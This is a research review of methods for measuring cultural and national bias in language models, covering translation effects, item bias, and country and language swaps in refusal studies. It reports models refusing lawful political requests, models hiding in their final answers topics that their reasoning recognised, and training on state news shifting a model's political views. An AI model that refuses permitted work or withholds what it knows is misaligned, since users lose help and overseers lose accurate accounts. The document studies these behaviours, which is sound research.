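Method bias comes from the way the test works. In one experiment, Scottish and Zambian children sorted miniature animals and vehicles equally well, but the Scottish children were better at sorting photographs of the same objects. In another, British children were better at copying a pattern with pencil and paper, and Zambian children were better at copying it in iron wire, which many Zambian boys use to make toys.

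Item bias, or differential item functioning, affects single questions. A question has it if people from two groups who are equally able, or equally anxious, have different chances of giving a particular answer.

Both the prompt and the translation can introduce method bias into tests of language models. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell without the prompt wording that its developer supplies. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) compared human and machine translations of the same exam questions. Models generally did better on the human translations in French, but in Yoruba, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did much better on the machine translations, perhaps because much of the Yoruba text they learned from was machine-translated. Zhang and colleagues took their general questions from this set, in which people translated or checked at least some of the Chinese, Arabic and French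 questions, while the Dutch, Greek, Nepali and Polish ones were only machine-translated. They therefore didn't measure language penalties in quite the same way in every language.

A test has measurement invariance if it works the same way in every group. Configural invariance, the loosest version, requires only that the same questions belong together in each group. Metric invariance also requires the same unit, so that a one-point difference means as much in one group as in another. Scalar invariance also requires the same zero point, which researchers need before they can compare scores directly between groups. Van de Vijver and Tanzer illustrate this last step with Celsius and Kelvin thermometers, which show the same rise when a room warms up but give different readings for its temperature.

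Zhang and colleagues calculate the home advantages they report by comparing changes in ability between languages. A constant error in the zero point cancels out in these comparisons, so they require only a common unit.

The best-known example of these checks is in PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. Grisay and colleagues (2007), in *Translation Equivalence Across PISA Countries*, describe how the organisers combine a check of each national translation with a statistical analysis of pupils' answers to decide whether each country's version is equivalent enough. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers check the translations of their cultural questions, but did not do this kind of statistical analysis. The native speakers rated between zero (Telugu) and 7% (Nepali) of the translations as poor.

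A faithful translation can still change a question's difficulty. The usual English name for the Qingming festival is Tomb-Sweeping Day, which gives away the answer to a question about what families do on that day.

Full invariance is rare even among people. In *A meeting report*, on a 2018 conference at the OECD, Avvisati, Le Donné and Paccagnella note that formal tests very often reject it for questionnaires in large international surveys. An OECD working paper, *Invariance analyses in large-scale studies*, suggests that the usual standard for scalar invariance may be too strict. It is therefore unremarkable for a language model to fail that standard, and the size of the failure matters more than the fact that it failed.

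### Measuring general capability without culture

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether an ability test can be free of culture. In Van de Vijver and Tanzer's account, Arthur Jensen held that group differences on a well-chosen test, such as Raven's puzzles with abstract shapes, are real differences in ability, while Jane Mercer held that people from some cultures are more familiar with such tests. A similar dispute arises whenever a researcher adjusts a cultural comparison for general capability, because any cultural bias in the capability score carries over into the adjustment.

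MMLU, the exam set behind many such scores, is not culturally neutral. Singh and colleagues drew 50 questions from each of its 57 subjects and asked 200 annotators which of the 2,850 required cultural knowledge, regional knowledge or knowledge of an English dialect. By majority vote, the annotators judged that 28% did. Of the questions tied to a single culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture and 3.1% East Asian culture. Of those tied to a single region, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. An American model's lead on MMLU could therefore come in small part from questions about its own culture and region.

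Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on the whole annotated sample, then separately on its culture-agnostic and culturally sensitive questions. Compared with the whole-sample ranking, an average of 3.4 models per language changed rank on the culture-agnostic questions and 5.7 on the culturally sensitive ones.

This difference exaggerates the effect of culture. The agnostic questions make up 72% of the baseline sample, so a ranking based on them was bound to resemble the baseline ranking. The sensitive set is also smaller, at 792 questions against 2,058, so its rankings vary more by chance. Random sets of 792 questions would have been a fairer baseline.

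The two sets also differ in subject. Science, engineering and mathematics account for 45% of the agnostic questions but only 3% of the sensitive ones, while the humanities account for 10% and 56% respectively. In both German and Spanish, the Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B rose one place on the agnostic questions and fell three on the sensitive ones. This could be because it knows less about the West, or just because it is better at mathematics than at history.

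Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, provide some evidence for the second explanation. They used the answers of 1,000 open-weight models to all 14,042 MMLU questions to estimate each model's ability in science and mathematics subjects and its ability in the rest. The gap between the two abilities had a standard deviation of 0.19 across models, but Qwen2-72B, an earlier and larger Qwen model, had a gap of 0.88 in favour of science and mathematics.

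Paquin and Jain conclude that MMLU mixes two abilities and mainly measures factual recall rather than reasoning. The first claim is well supported, although the two abilities correlate at .965, so a single score summarises most models well. The second claim is weaker because it treats the non-science subjects, which supply 78% of the questions, as tests of recall. Paquin and Jain acknowledge that college biology requires a lot of memorising and that formal logic requires reasoning.

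They also warn that a user who picks the 50 best models by total score would miss 22% of the 50 best at science and mathematics. But that user would also miss 14% of the 50 best on a random set of questions of the same size, and the difference could be due to chance.

Even so, the choice of capability test can determine which country's models score higher after adjustment. In the earlier invented test of Chinese customs, the American models led by six points but were also ten points more capable, so adjusting for capability gave the Chinese models a four-point lead. Suppose that the ten-point gap was measured on a test of recall, and that the gap on a test of mathematics is only five points, with the same slope of 1. Adjusting for mathematics instead would leave the American models one point ahead.

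A researcher can reduce this problem by using culture-agnostic questions and reporting results for two or more kinds of capability. The score still isn't free of culture, because the questions come from English-language exams, and familiarity with such exams may differ, as familiarity with photographs did in the experiment with children.

### How questions change difficulty in translation

Dhar and colleagues directly tested whether questions stay equally difficult across languages. They gave 102 models 250 arithmetic word problems, translated from English into ten other languages, and gave 103 models 400 questions from Global-MMLU in seven languages. They fitted a separate Rasch model for each language and, for the MMLU questions, for each of six subject areas within each language.

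Difficulty estimates from separate fits can't be compared directly, because each fit sets its own zero point. If every problem looks a logit harder in Swahili, the models may just be worse at Swahili. Dhar and colleagues therefore lined up the scales using anchor items, the quarter of the problems whose order of difficulty varied least across languages. Suppose the anchors are on average 0.8 logits harder on the Swahili scale than on the English one, and another problem is 2.0 logits harder. Of that 2.0, 0.8 logits reflect the language as a whole, so the problem's own shift is 1.2 logits.

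Of the arithmetic problems they tested in this way, 48.3% had a significant shift relative to English, averaged over the ten languages. The average shift for all tested problems, ignoring its direction, was 1.14 logits. For the MMLU questions the figures were 31.8% and 1.50 logits, but they varied a lot by language:

| Language | MMLU questions with a significant shift | Average size of shift (logits) |
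|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21.0% | 1.05 |
| French | 22.4% | 1.12 |
| German | 25.3% | 1.33 |
| Chinese | 26.1% | 1.42 |
| Japanese | 26.6% | 1.41 |
| Swahili | 69.1% | 2.67 |

Without Swahili, the MMLU averages fall to 24% and 1.27 logits. The percentages also exclude the anchors, which Dhar and colleagues chose because they were stable. If none of the 63 arithmetic anchors shifted, then about 36% of all 250 problems shifted.

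The average sizes are probably too high as well. Estimates based on about 100 models contain random error, which doesn't cancel out in an average that ignores direction. With a standard error of 0.5 logits, for example, the average shift would be about 0.4 even if no question had really changed. The MMLU questions have larger shifts than the arithmetic problems but fewer significant ones, which suggests that their estimates are noisier.

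It is unclear whether translation affects science questions less than questions in other subjects. Dhar and colleagues report that the order of difficulty of science questions is more consistent across languages, with an agreement of .65 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with .56 for other subjects. Yet science, engineering and mathematics had the highest share of significant shifts (45.1%), and the humanities had the lowest (23.5%).

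Both results can be true if the science questions start with a wider range of difficulty. Two questions at −3 and +3 logits can each move two logits towards the middle and still keep their order. The shifts matter more than the order for a comparison that relies on equal difficulty, so researchers shouldn't assume that science questions are equally difficult in every language.

Dhar and colleagues also let questions differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones, which the Rasch model does not allow. A question's sharpness in one language correlated with its sharpness in another at only about .10 on average. Random error doesn't fully explain this, because estimates from two halves of the models correlated at about .61 within the same language. A question's sharpness therefore seems to depend heavily on its wording. If translation made a set of questions less sharp overall,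 a logit would no longer be the same unit in both languages, which would distort even a comparison of changes.

Dhar and colleagues included only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Larger models might interpret clumsy translations more accurately, in which case their shifts would be smaller.

### What the shifts do to comparisons between countries

A method that assumes equal difficulty attributes any change in difficulty to the model:

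apparent change in ability = real change in ability − average shift in the questions' difficulty

The average here keeps the direction of each shift, so a question that becomes one logit harder cancels one that becomes one logit easier. If the shifts have no overall direction, they will mostly cancel over a large set of questions. Suppose that the shifts for Chinese cultural questions are independent, normally distributed around zero, and have the same average size as those for the MMLU questions in Chinese, 1.42 logits. Their standard deviation would then be about 1.8 logits, and the average over the 1,000 Chinese questions used by Zhang and colleagues would typically be off by only 0.06 logits.

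Small sets are less safe. The same calculation gives 0.12 logits for the 139 French cultural questions and 0.21 for the 73 Japanese ones.

Some evidence suggests that shifts mostly average out when ranking models. Dhar and colleagues used the Rasch model to select the most informative half of the MMLU questions in one language, then ranked new models on those questions in another language. The median correlation with the ranking on the full set was .877. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a test of regional knowledge, also found that models keep much the same order across languages. But a ranking stays the same when questions become harder for every model, so the measured gap between two languages could still be wrong.

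Shifts in difficulty distort the results much more when they mostly go in one direction and affect only one set of questions. If half of the cultural questions became 1.5 logits harder in English and the rest stayed the same, the cultural questions would be 0.75 logits harder on average, which is as large as the average KnowledgeGap Zhang and colleagues found.

The results from Dhar and colleagues can't show whether this happened, because they studied only questions translated out of English, and the cultural questions were translated into English. Their anchors would also hide a general shift. If translation made every question 0.5 logits harder, the anchors would become harder too, and the correction would remove the 0.5. Their results therefore show how unevenly translation affects questions, but provide little evidence of how much harder it makes a test overall.

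The comparison between countries is less affected by these shifts, because a shift that is the same for every model cancels out. The shifts of 1.14 and 1.50 logits cannot be compared directly with the smaller home advantages in knowledge (0.70 logits for Chinese models, 0.60 for UAE models and 0.30 for French ones), because the shifts are measured on single questions, ignoring direction, while the home advantages are averages over whole sets of questions.

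Translation could create a false home advantage only if it affected a region's own models and other models differently. If the affected questions became 1.5 logits harder in English for the other models but not for the home models, producing the observed advantage would require this to happen to about 47% of the Chinese questions, 40% of the Arabic ones or 20% of the French ones (only 28 questions). The Chinese result therefore seems fairly robust to this problem, but the French one does not.

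Even if a test were equally difficult in every language, results would still differ between countries that share a language. *INCLUDE-2.0* compared 22 models' scores on regional questions in Spanish and in English, and found that the benefit of asking in Spanish varied between Spanish-speaking countries. A home advantage measured with questions from Spain might not hold for Peru.

### Human questionnaires lose their structure in models

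For expressed values, the models' answers may not meet even the loosest standard, configural invariance. A questionnaire for people usually relies on groups of statements whose answers are correlated. In the Big Five, the standard set of personality traits, people who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves outgoing and to deny being quiet, so a psychologist can combine these answers into one score for extraversion.

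*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) summarises several studies in which models' answers did not group into the Big Five traits. The models tended to agree with statements regardless of their content, yet their answers were consistent enough to pass the usual checks of reliability. A model that agrees both that it is talkative and that it is quiet gets a middling score for extraversion, which does not show how talkative it is.

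Contreras then tested whether questions written for models would work better. He wrote 300 items about behaviour such as refusing harmless requests and adding unnecessary disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. The answers formed five groups, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. None had a statistically significant correlation with a Big Five trait after correction for the number of comparisons. The groups reappeared when he split the data in half, but a stricter test of the whole structure gave a fit of only .53 to .65, and researchers usually want at least .90.

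The scores also failed to predict how the models behaved. Contreras collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them. Across models, the correlation between self-description and human rating averaged .09. For guardedness it was −.14, even though people and AI judges broadly agreed on which models were guarded. The highest correlation was .40, for verbosity, but with 25 models even that could be due to chance.

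These results concern personality and habits, so they may not apply fully to moral opinions. Still, they make it risky to compare Chinese and American models on a combined score for something such as loyalty. Haslett and colleagues avoided part of the problem by comparing ratings of individual statements, which doesn't require the statements to form the same groups in models as in people. But this method still assumes that each statement means roughly the same thing to a model as to a person. Libovický found that a model's answers correlate in ways seen in no human population, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

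A model's scores can also change when a test is translated. *AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave six models 21 questionnaires designed for humans, in eight languages. Without special prompting, the models gave valid answers to only 70% of the questions. In 43 of the 112 categories measured, some scores differed from the English ones by 5% to 20.2% of the maximum score. The largest difference was in Arabic, on a scale for how far a person's self-worth depends on God's love. Arabic text may have led the models to express more religious views, or the translated statements may have been easier to agree with.

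Shao and colleagues compared each model's answers to single items in Chinese and English. They don't call the differences they looked for differential item functioning, because they did not first match the answers on an underlying trait. Without this matching, a researcher can't tell whether a statement's meaning has changed or the model is, for example, more agreeable in Chinese in general.

### Testing for bias by country of origin

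All these tests compare languages. A test by country of origin would keep the language the same and measure whether a question is harder for American models than for equally capable Chinese ones. The most common method for human test-takers, the Mantel-Haenszel test, sorts them into levels by score and compares the two groups within each level.

Suppose that 30 Chinese and 30 American models answer a question about red envelopes in English, and that the researcher first sorts them by their scores on general questions:

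| General score | Chinese models right | American models right |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 of 20 (45%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| High | 9 of 10 (90%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| All | 18 of 30 (60%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |

The totals are identical, but the Chinese models are 15 points ahead at each level. At each level, the Mantel-Haenszel method multiplies the number of Chinese models that were right by the number of American models that were wrong, and divides by the number of models at that level. It adds up the results, then divides by the same sum with the countries swapped:

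odds ratio = (9 × 7 ÷ 30 + 9 × 5 ÷ 30) ÷ (3 × 11 ÷ 30 + 15 × 1 ÷ 30) = 3.6 ÷ 1.6 = 2.25

At equal general ability, a Chinese model's odds of answering correctly are 2.25 times an American model's, a difference of 0.81 logits. With only 30 models per country, chance could easily produce a difference this large on a single question.

The result depends on which score the researcher uses to match models. If Chinese models had the same advantage on every question about Chinese customs, matching on the total score for those questions would remove the advantage, and no question would stand out. Matching on culture-agnostic questions avoids this.

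The meaning of a flagged question depends on the purpose of the test. In a general capability test, a question about red envelopes that favours Chinese models is biased and should probably be removed. In a test of Chinese customs, the same question may be what the researcher is looking for. A pattern across questions is more informative than any single question. Local knowledge is a likely explanation if the questions that favour Chinese models are mostly about China, but not if they are mostly about chemistry.

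Nobody seems to have published such a test by country. Paquin and Jain come closest, using a Mantel-Haenszel test to compare model families on MMLU questions. They used 319 models from Meta's Llama family as the reference group and matched models across ten levels of ability. The test flagged 42.9% of questions for the French Mixtral family, 44.9% for the South Korean Solar family and 30.2% for the Chinese Yi family.

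Model families clearly differ in which questions are hard for them, but there is little sign that culture is the reason. The Chinese family differed least from Llama. In all three comparisons, the share of flagged questions was at least seven percentage points higher in science and mathematics than in other subjects, although nearly all the culturally sensitive questions are in the other subjects. Differences in training data or mathematical skill seem more likely causes. One family per country is too few to separate the effect of a country from that of a company.

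To test the home advantage, a researcher would have to consider a model's origin and the test language together. They could estimate how much each Chinese cultural question changes in difficulty between Chinese and English, once for Chinese models and once for American models of similar ability. If the extra difficulty in English for Chinese models is spread over most questions, it probably reflects how those models store knowledge about China. If it comes from a few dozen questions, native speakers could check whether the translations of those questions are the cause.

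## Comparing a model with itself

Because two models differ in many ways, a researcher can instead ask one model the same question twice and change a single detail, such as the language, the description of the user or the country the question is about. The model's size, training and general capability stay the same, so they cannot by themselves explain a difference between the two answers.

Suppose a cautious model refuses 50% of requests about protests in China and 45% of the same requests about Canada. A less cautious model refuses 30% and 5%. The cautious model refuses more requests about China, but changing the country to Canada lowers its refusal rate by only five percentage points, compared with 25 for the other model.

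Each kind of change leaves more than one possible explanation for a difference in the answers. Changing the language affects how accurately the model interprets the question and also gives a clue to where the user lives. Describing the user avoids the language problem, but the answer may then reflect a stereotype of that user. Naming a different country changes what information the model has about the place, and an activity that is harmless in one country may be dangerous in another.

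### Changing the country in the question

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu and colleagues gave ten models 216 political requests in English, all written as if by an ordinary citizen. Each request concerned one of 18 topics, such as tax reform or rules for the press. The user wanted either to organise a lawful, peaceful action, such as a petition or a strike, or to write about the topic alone. The user also either supported or opposed the government's policy.

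Every request came in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place. Only the names of the cities and the government changed. The tax request, for example, was about Suzhou and Chongqing, Toronto and Vancouver, or the invented Pinehill and Lakeside. The models refused these shares of the requests:

| Models | China | Foreign country | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
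| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

General caution cannot explain the Chinese models' 62-point gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about foreign countries, because the requests were otherwise identical. Differences in knowledge are also an unlikely explanation. The models have a lot of information about Toronto and none about the fictional Pinehill, yet the Chinese models refused requests about real foreign places and fictional ones at similar rates.

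The type of activity also mattered. Across all three settings, the Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to organise something and 32.6% of requests to write something alone. They refused to help organise support for the government (53.7%) more often than to help one person criticise it (41.7%). Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. Organising raised refusals by only eight percentage points for non-political events such as a book drive, so organising in itself was not the main trigger.

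The American models also refused more often when the setting was China. Almost all of these refusals were of requests for help with organising, and the published rates imply that the models refused about 45% of such requests set in China. A plausible reason is that organising a strike in Wuhan could get the user into serious trouble. The same concern may explain some of the Chinese models' refusals, but not why they sometimes declined to help a person write in support of the government.

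The gap also depended on the test's language. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models' gap between China and foreign countries fell from 62 points to 18. In Chinese, the models more often gave partial help with heavy qualifications, which did not count as a refusal. Counting these answers as failures to help raised the gap to 32 points, still about half of what it was in English.

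The same study shows how much weaker a comparison between groups of models can be. The researchers matched 58 harmful political requests with 58 non-political ones of similar severity. The difference in refusal rates between the Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for the political requests. But there are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and 17 of them gave a result at least that large. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini changed the estimate to −0.9 points. In contrast, all four Chinese models refused much more often when the country in a request changed to China, with increases ranging from 38 points for Doubao to 79 points for DeepSeek.

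Liu and colleagues say that comparing models by origin cannot identify a causal effect of regulation on refusals. The country swap shows that a model treats China differently, "but not why that sensitivity arose". They also counted blocks by a provider's content filter as refusals, so the results do not separate refusals the model learned from blocks added by the provider's online service.

### Changing the language of the question

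The largest study of language swaps, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that state-controlled news has affected even American models. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read pairs of answers, both translated into the same language, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt to be more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, they picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable about half the time, so prompting in Chinese does not seem to make GPT-3.5's answers more positive in general.

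The effect was bigger in larger models. An AI judge found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and in 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. Comparing this effect between countries therefore still requires models of similar strength, as with the KnowledgeGap.

To find a cause, Waight and colleagues looked for state-controlled news in training data. They compared a large public collection of Chinese web text with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. About 1.64% of the documents shared long passages with those articles, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was 3% to 24%. Commercial models could also complete 3% to almost 10% of distinctive phrases from this material, which suggests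 they had seen it in training.

They then tested whether such text changes a model. They further trained copies of Llama 2 13B, an American open-weight model with little Chinese in its training data, each on one of three kinds of Chinese text: news scripted by the state, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web pages. They then gave every copy the same kind of English post-training. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. The other two kinds of text had a smaller effect.

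When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democracy. The effect was strongest in Chinese, but it also appeared in other languages, especially Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese.

This experiment is good evidence that text alone can produce a pro-government lean, even when no Chinese company builds the model. It is weaker evidence of how much of the lean in commercial models comes from text. News added at the end of training probably has more influence than the same news scattered through the original training text, and Waight and colleagues say they do not know how closely the experiment imitates commercial practice.

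A comparison of 37 other countries supports the same conclusion. The researchers chose countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, and asked four American models about each country in that language and in English. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the countries with the most press freedom, the answers differed little or leaned slightly the other way. The models' poor proficiency in some languages is unlikely to explain this pattern, since Icelandic and Estonian, which are spoken in countries with a free press, also have few speakers and little text online. But the result is only a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways.

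In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) tested whether the language effect differs between Chinese and American models. The study comes from Vals AI, a company that sells evaluations of AI models. It used hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China, in five languages, to test models from several countries. Most models gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences between languages were much larger in the Chinese models than in the American ones.

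Chinese models may react more strongly because they learned from more Chinese text, or because their developers are stricter about answers that mainland users will read. But the lean is not fixed. Ozerov found that some versions of Qwen leaned less towards China after other developers had trained them further.

Ozerov scored answers from a stated political standpoint. An answer counted as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, sided with government authority, or described the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". Someone in Beijing might put the neutral point elsewhere, but that would not change the difference between a model's scores in two languages, because both scores would shift by the same amount. Disagreement about which answers lean further than others would still affect the difference, and so would the way refusals are scored if a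 model refuses more often in one language.

The answer format also affected the results. When models had to answer yes or no, results changed, sometimes substantially, and their written reasoning discussed much more often what answer the tester expected. The small difference between results in Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, the script used mainly in Taiwan and Hong Kong, was much stronger in a multiple-choice test than in open answers.

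One small study found the opposite language effect. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status in Traditional Chinese and in English. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, counted an answer as a pass only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government. DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese and one in English, Qwen 2.5 72B passed three and two, and Kimi K2.5 passed two and one. Ko suggests the developers deliberately trained these models to spread Chinese government narratives to English speakers.

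The data are too thin to support this. DeepSeek's two scores differ by four questions, and even if all four went the same way, chance would produce a result that one-sided one time in eight. The other two models differed by a single question. The script could also matter, since a question in Traditional Chinese suggests a user in Taiwan or Hong Kong. Ko's results also illustrate another problem with language swaps. Qwen3 Max failed all ten questions in both languages, so its language effect was zero, but only because its score could not fall further.

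Switching the language of a prompt also changes answers that have nothing to do with politics. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, without any cultural details. Five models answered each request ten times in each of six languages, and another AI model scored the answers. Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew consistently scored lower than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese.

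The researchers then translated all the answers into English and asked the judge which culture each one reflected. It usually picked a culture associated with the original language. Someone who asks for business advice in Hindi probably lives in India, so an Indian setting may be helpful. But the change of language that altered the setting also lowered the quality of the advice. Jain and Chopra conclude that the change in cultural context affects quality, but a model's weaker Hindi could lower the quality even if the context stayed the same.

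They also translated more than 750 factual questions about 29 regions and gave them to the Chinese model Qwen3-14B. Its accuracy on questions about particular countries varied significantly between languages. Adding different random strings of characters to the questions did not produce similar variation, so the language effect is probably more than a general sensitivity to changes in the prompt.

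### Changing the stated user or setting

A model may answer differently in Chinese because it recalls different text, or because it infers that the user is in China and adapts. To test the second explanation, Ozerov kept the question the same and told the model it was working inside a company in a particular country. Some models, both American and Chinese, gave answers more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. Part of the language effect may therefore come from adapting to an assumed audience. That part would be closer to a product choice than to a belief absorbed from Chinese text.

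Naming a nationality in the prompt seems to affect a model's expressed values more than changing the language does. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested ten models in 11 languages on 63 questions from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's survey. Some prompts asked how a person in general would answer, and others asked how a person of a given nationality, such as Turkish, would answer. Naming the nationality brought the answers closer to those of people in that country than translating the question did. Doing both brought them no closer than naming the nationality in an English prompt. However, Haslett and colleagues found that language and an assigned nationality had effects of similar size.

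Neither change removed the models' shared lean. Whatever their origin, the ten models remained closest to the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. They gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on some, such as social tolerance.

The study also shows that translating a question can change its meaning. One survey question is whether casual sex is justifiable. The official German version refers to fleeting relationships with frequently changing partners, and the Arabic version refers to sex outside marriage. A model with the same opinion in every language could reasonably give a different answer to each version.

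The number of usable answers also varied by language. When prompted for a general human perspective, GPT-3.5 gave a valid answer to all the questions in Hindi but to only 38% in Russian and 42% in Chinese. Qwen answered every question in every language. A comparison of GPT-3.5's opinions in Hindi and Russian could therefore have selection bias.

### Telling missing knowledge from withheld knowledge

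If a model gives no useful answer about a banned protest, it may never have learned about the protest, or it may have been trained not to discuss it. The model may have the knowledge even if it fails repeatedly, and one correct answer in any setting proves that it does. Researchers therefore look for a setting in which the model is less likely to withhold an answer.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can compare the reasoning with the answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) did this for DeepSeek-R1 in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. They asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. The service blocked the request or returned nothing for only 12 topics (1.9%). For another 72 (about 11%), the final answer contained none of the topic's keywords, although the reasoning did. This never happened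 for 20 topics unrelated to China.

These figures show that the model recognised the subject and then avoided it, but not that it knew anything more about the subject, because the keywords were already in the question and the reasoning could have just repeated them. There were also only 20 neutral topics. If the model avoided 11% of all topics, sensitive or not, there would be about a one in ten chance of finding no cases among those 20.

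A second test by Qiu and colleagues comes closer to detecting withheld information. They gave R1's reasoning to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and had it write the final answer. V3's answers often included words missing from R1's, such as "transparency", "data" and "government". Any two models will word their answers differently, but the differences were larger for topics such as public health and social rights than for the neutral topics. An even more convincing test would check the reasoning for specific facts, such as the date of a protest, that appear in neither the question nor the answer.

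Researchers can also change the task. Liu and colleagues asked the four Chinese models to classify the political requests by whether they involved organising people, without carrying them out. Three of the models completed the task and correctly classified 95.2% of the requests for solo criticism of the government. The same three models had earlier refused about a fifth of the requests they classified as not involving organising, when asked in English to carry them out. They could evidently tell solo writing from organising, so misunderstanding the difference does not explain these refusals.

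The fourth model, Doubao, refused to classify requests about political organising in China in 61 of 72 attempts and never refused to classify the non-political events. Its refusals are selective, but they make it impossible to tell how well it understands the requests it refused.

A third approach is to compare sensitive questions with less sensitive ones. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, 100 times each. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while no American model refused more than 2.8%. The gap between the Chinese and American models was much smaller for 30 less sensitive questions. If the Chinese models were simply weaker or more cautious, they should have done about as badly on the less sensitive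 questions too.

People in China can discuss less sensitive topics openly, so Chinese training text probably covers them better. A real lack of knowledge of sensitive topics could therefore produce some of the same pattern. The ideal control would be questions about events that are equally obscure but politically harmless.

Wrong answers are harder to interpret than refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu treat such answers as a sign of censorship, but less capable models also make up biographies when they have little information about a person. Low capability is a poor explanation for DeepSeek's wrong answers, since it is the most recent of the four Chinese models and about 22% of its responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models.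 Repeating the question could help distinguish censorship from low capability in individual cases, because made-up details usually change between attempts, while a trained evasion is more likely to recur in similar words.

Pan and Xu also compared models' answers in Chinese and English to test whether training text explains the refusals. Models refused more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. They conclude that training text cannot be the whole explanation. This seems right, but the test probably underestimates the role of text. In the training experiment by Waight and colleagues, Chinese news also affected answers in English, and comparing the two languages misses the part of the effect that they share.

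Even a real gap in a model's knowledge can have a political cause. Chinese censors have spent decades removing material about protests from the internet, so a model trained on what remains may have little information about protests, even if its developer never trained it to refuse anything.

### Comparing the effect between countries

The strongest version of this design measures the effect of a swap within each model and then compares its size between countries. For the country swap by Liu and colleagues, the calculation is

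(86.1 − 24.0) − (22.9 − 0.0) = 39.2 percentage points.

The first subtraction in each bracket removes a model's general tendency to refuse. Subtracting the American result then removes whatever makes China a more sensitive subject for models from both countries, such as the risk to the user. The remaining 39 points reflect a difference between the two groups of developers. The larger language effect that Ozerov found in Chinese models is the same kind of evidence.

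The result of this calculation depends on the scale. In percentage points, the effect of naming China is nearly three times as large in the Chinese models as in the American ones, but in odds it is not. Naming China multiplied the Chinese models' odds of refusing by about 20. The American models refused none of the 288 foreign requests, so their odds ratio has no exact value, but it would be about 29 if their true refusal rate on those requests were 1%.

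Percentage points are the better measure for users, who care how often they get help. They are a less reliable measure of how strongly a model reacts to the word "China", because the American models started from zero refusals and many may have moved closer to refusing without refusing. A researcher could reduce this problem by choosing requests that both groups refuse about 20% of the time in a neutral setting.

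A fair comparison also needs to treat the two countries alike. Several of the foreign requests were set in American cities, and the American models refused none of them, so they showed no special caution about lawful activism at home. But Liu and colleagues built the requests around a contrast between organising people and expressing an opinion, drawn from research on Chinese censorship. American companies might be more cautious about other subjects, and the same design could test for that.

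The 39-point difference could come from law, company policy or culture, and the swap cannot show how much each contributes. Among Chinese models, the effect of naming China ranged from 38 to 79 points. Their developers all face the same national rules, so company policy or training data must account for some of that variation. Ozerov also found that DeepSeek's latest model often refuses political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refuse and more often endorse the official position.

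Some evidence suggests that law influences how often models refuse. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. But this is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain the difference.

Culture is the hardest of the three to isolate. A Chinese engineer may think it irresponsible for a chatbot to help organise a strike, partly because of the law. Every Chinese company in these studies works under Chinese law and hires mostly from the same society, so no change to the prompt can separate culture from law. Subjects that the rules do not cover would make a better test. If switching to Chinese changed Chinese models' advice about caring for elderly parents more than it changed the advice of equally capable American models,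 censorship would be an unlikely cause. The training text or the company's idea of its customers could still explain the difference.

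## Experiments that change one part of training

Researchers who control a model's training can change either its training text or its post-training and keep the other the same. Changing the prompt cannot separate the effects of the two, because both have already shaped the finished model. Waight and colleagues ran this kind of experiment by adding Chinese state news to the training of copies of one Llama model. Unlike two companies' products, copies of the same base model share everything up to the step that the researchers changed, so any later difference in behaviour comes from either that step or chance variation between training runs.

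### The ideal experiment

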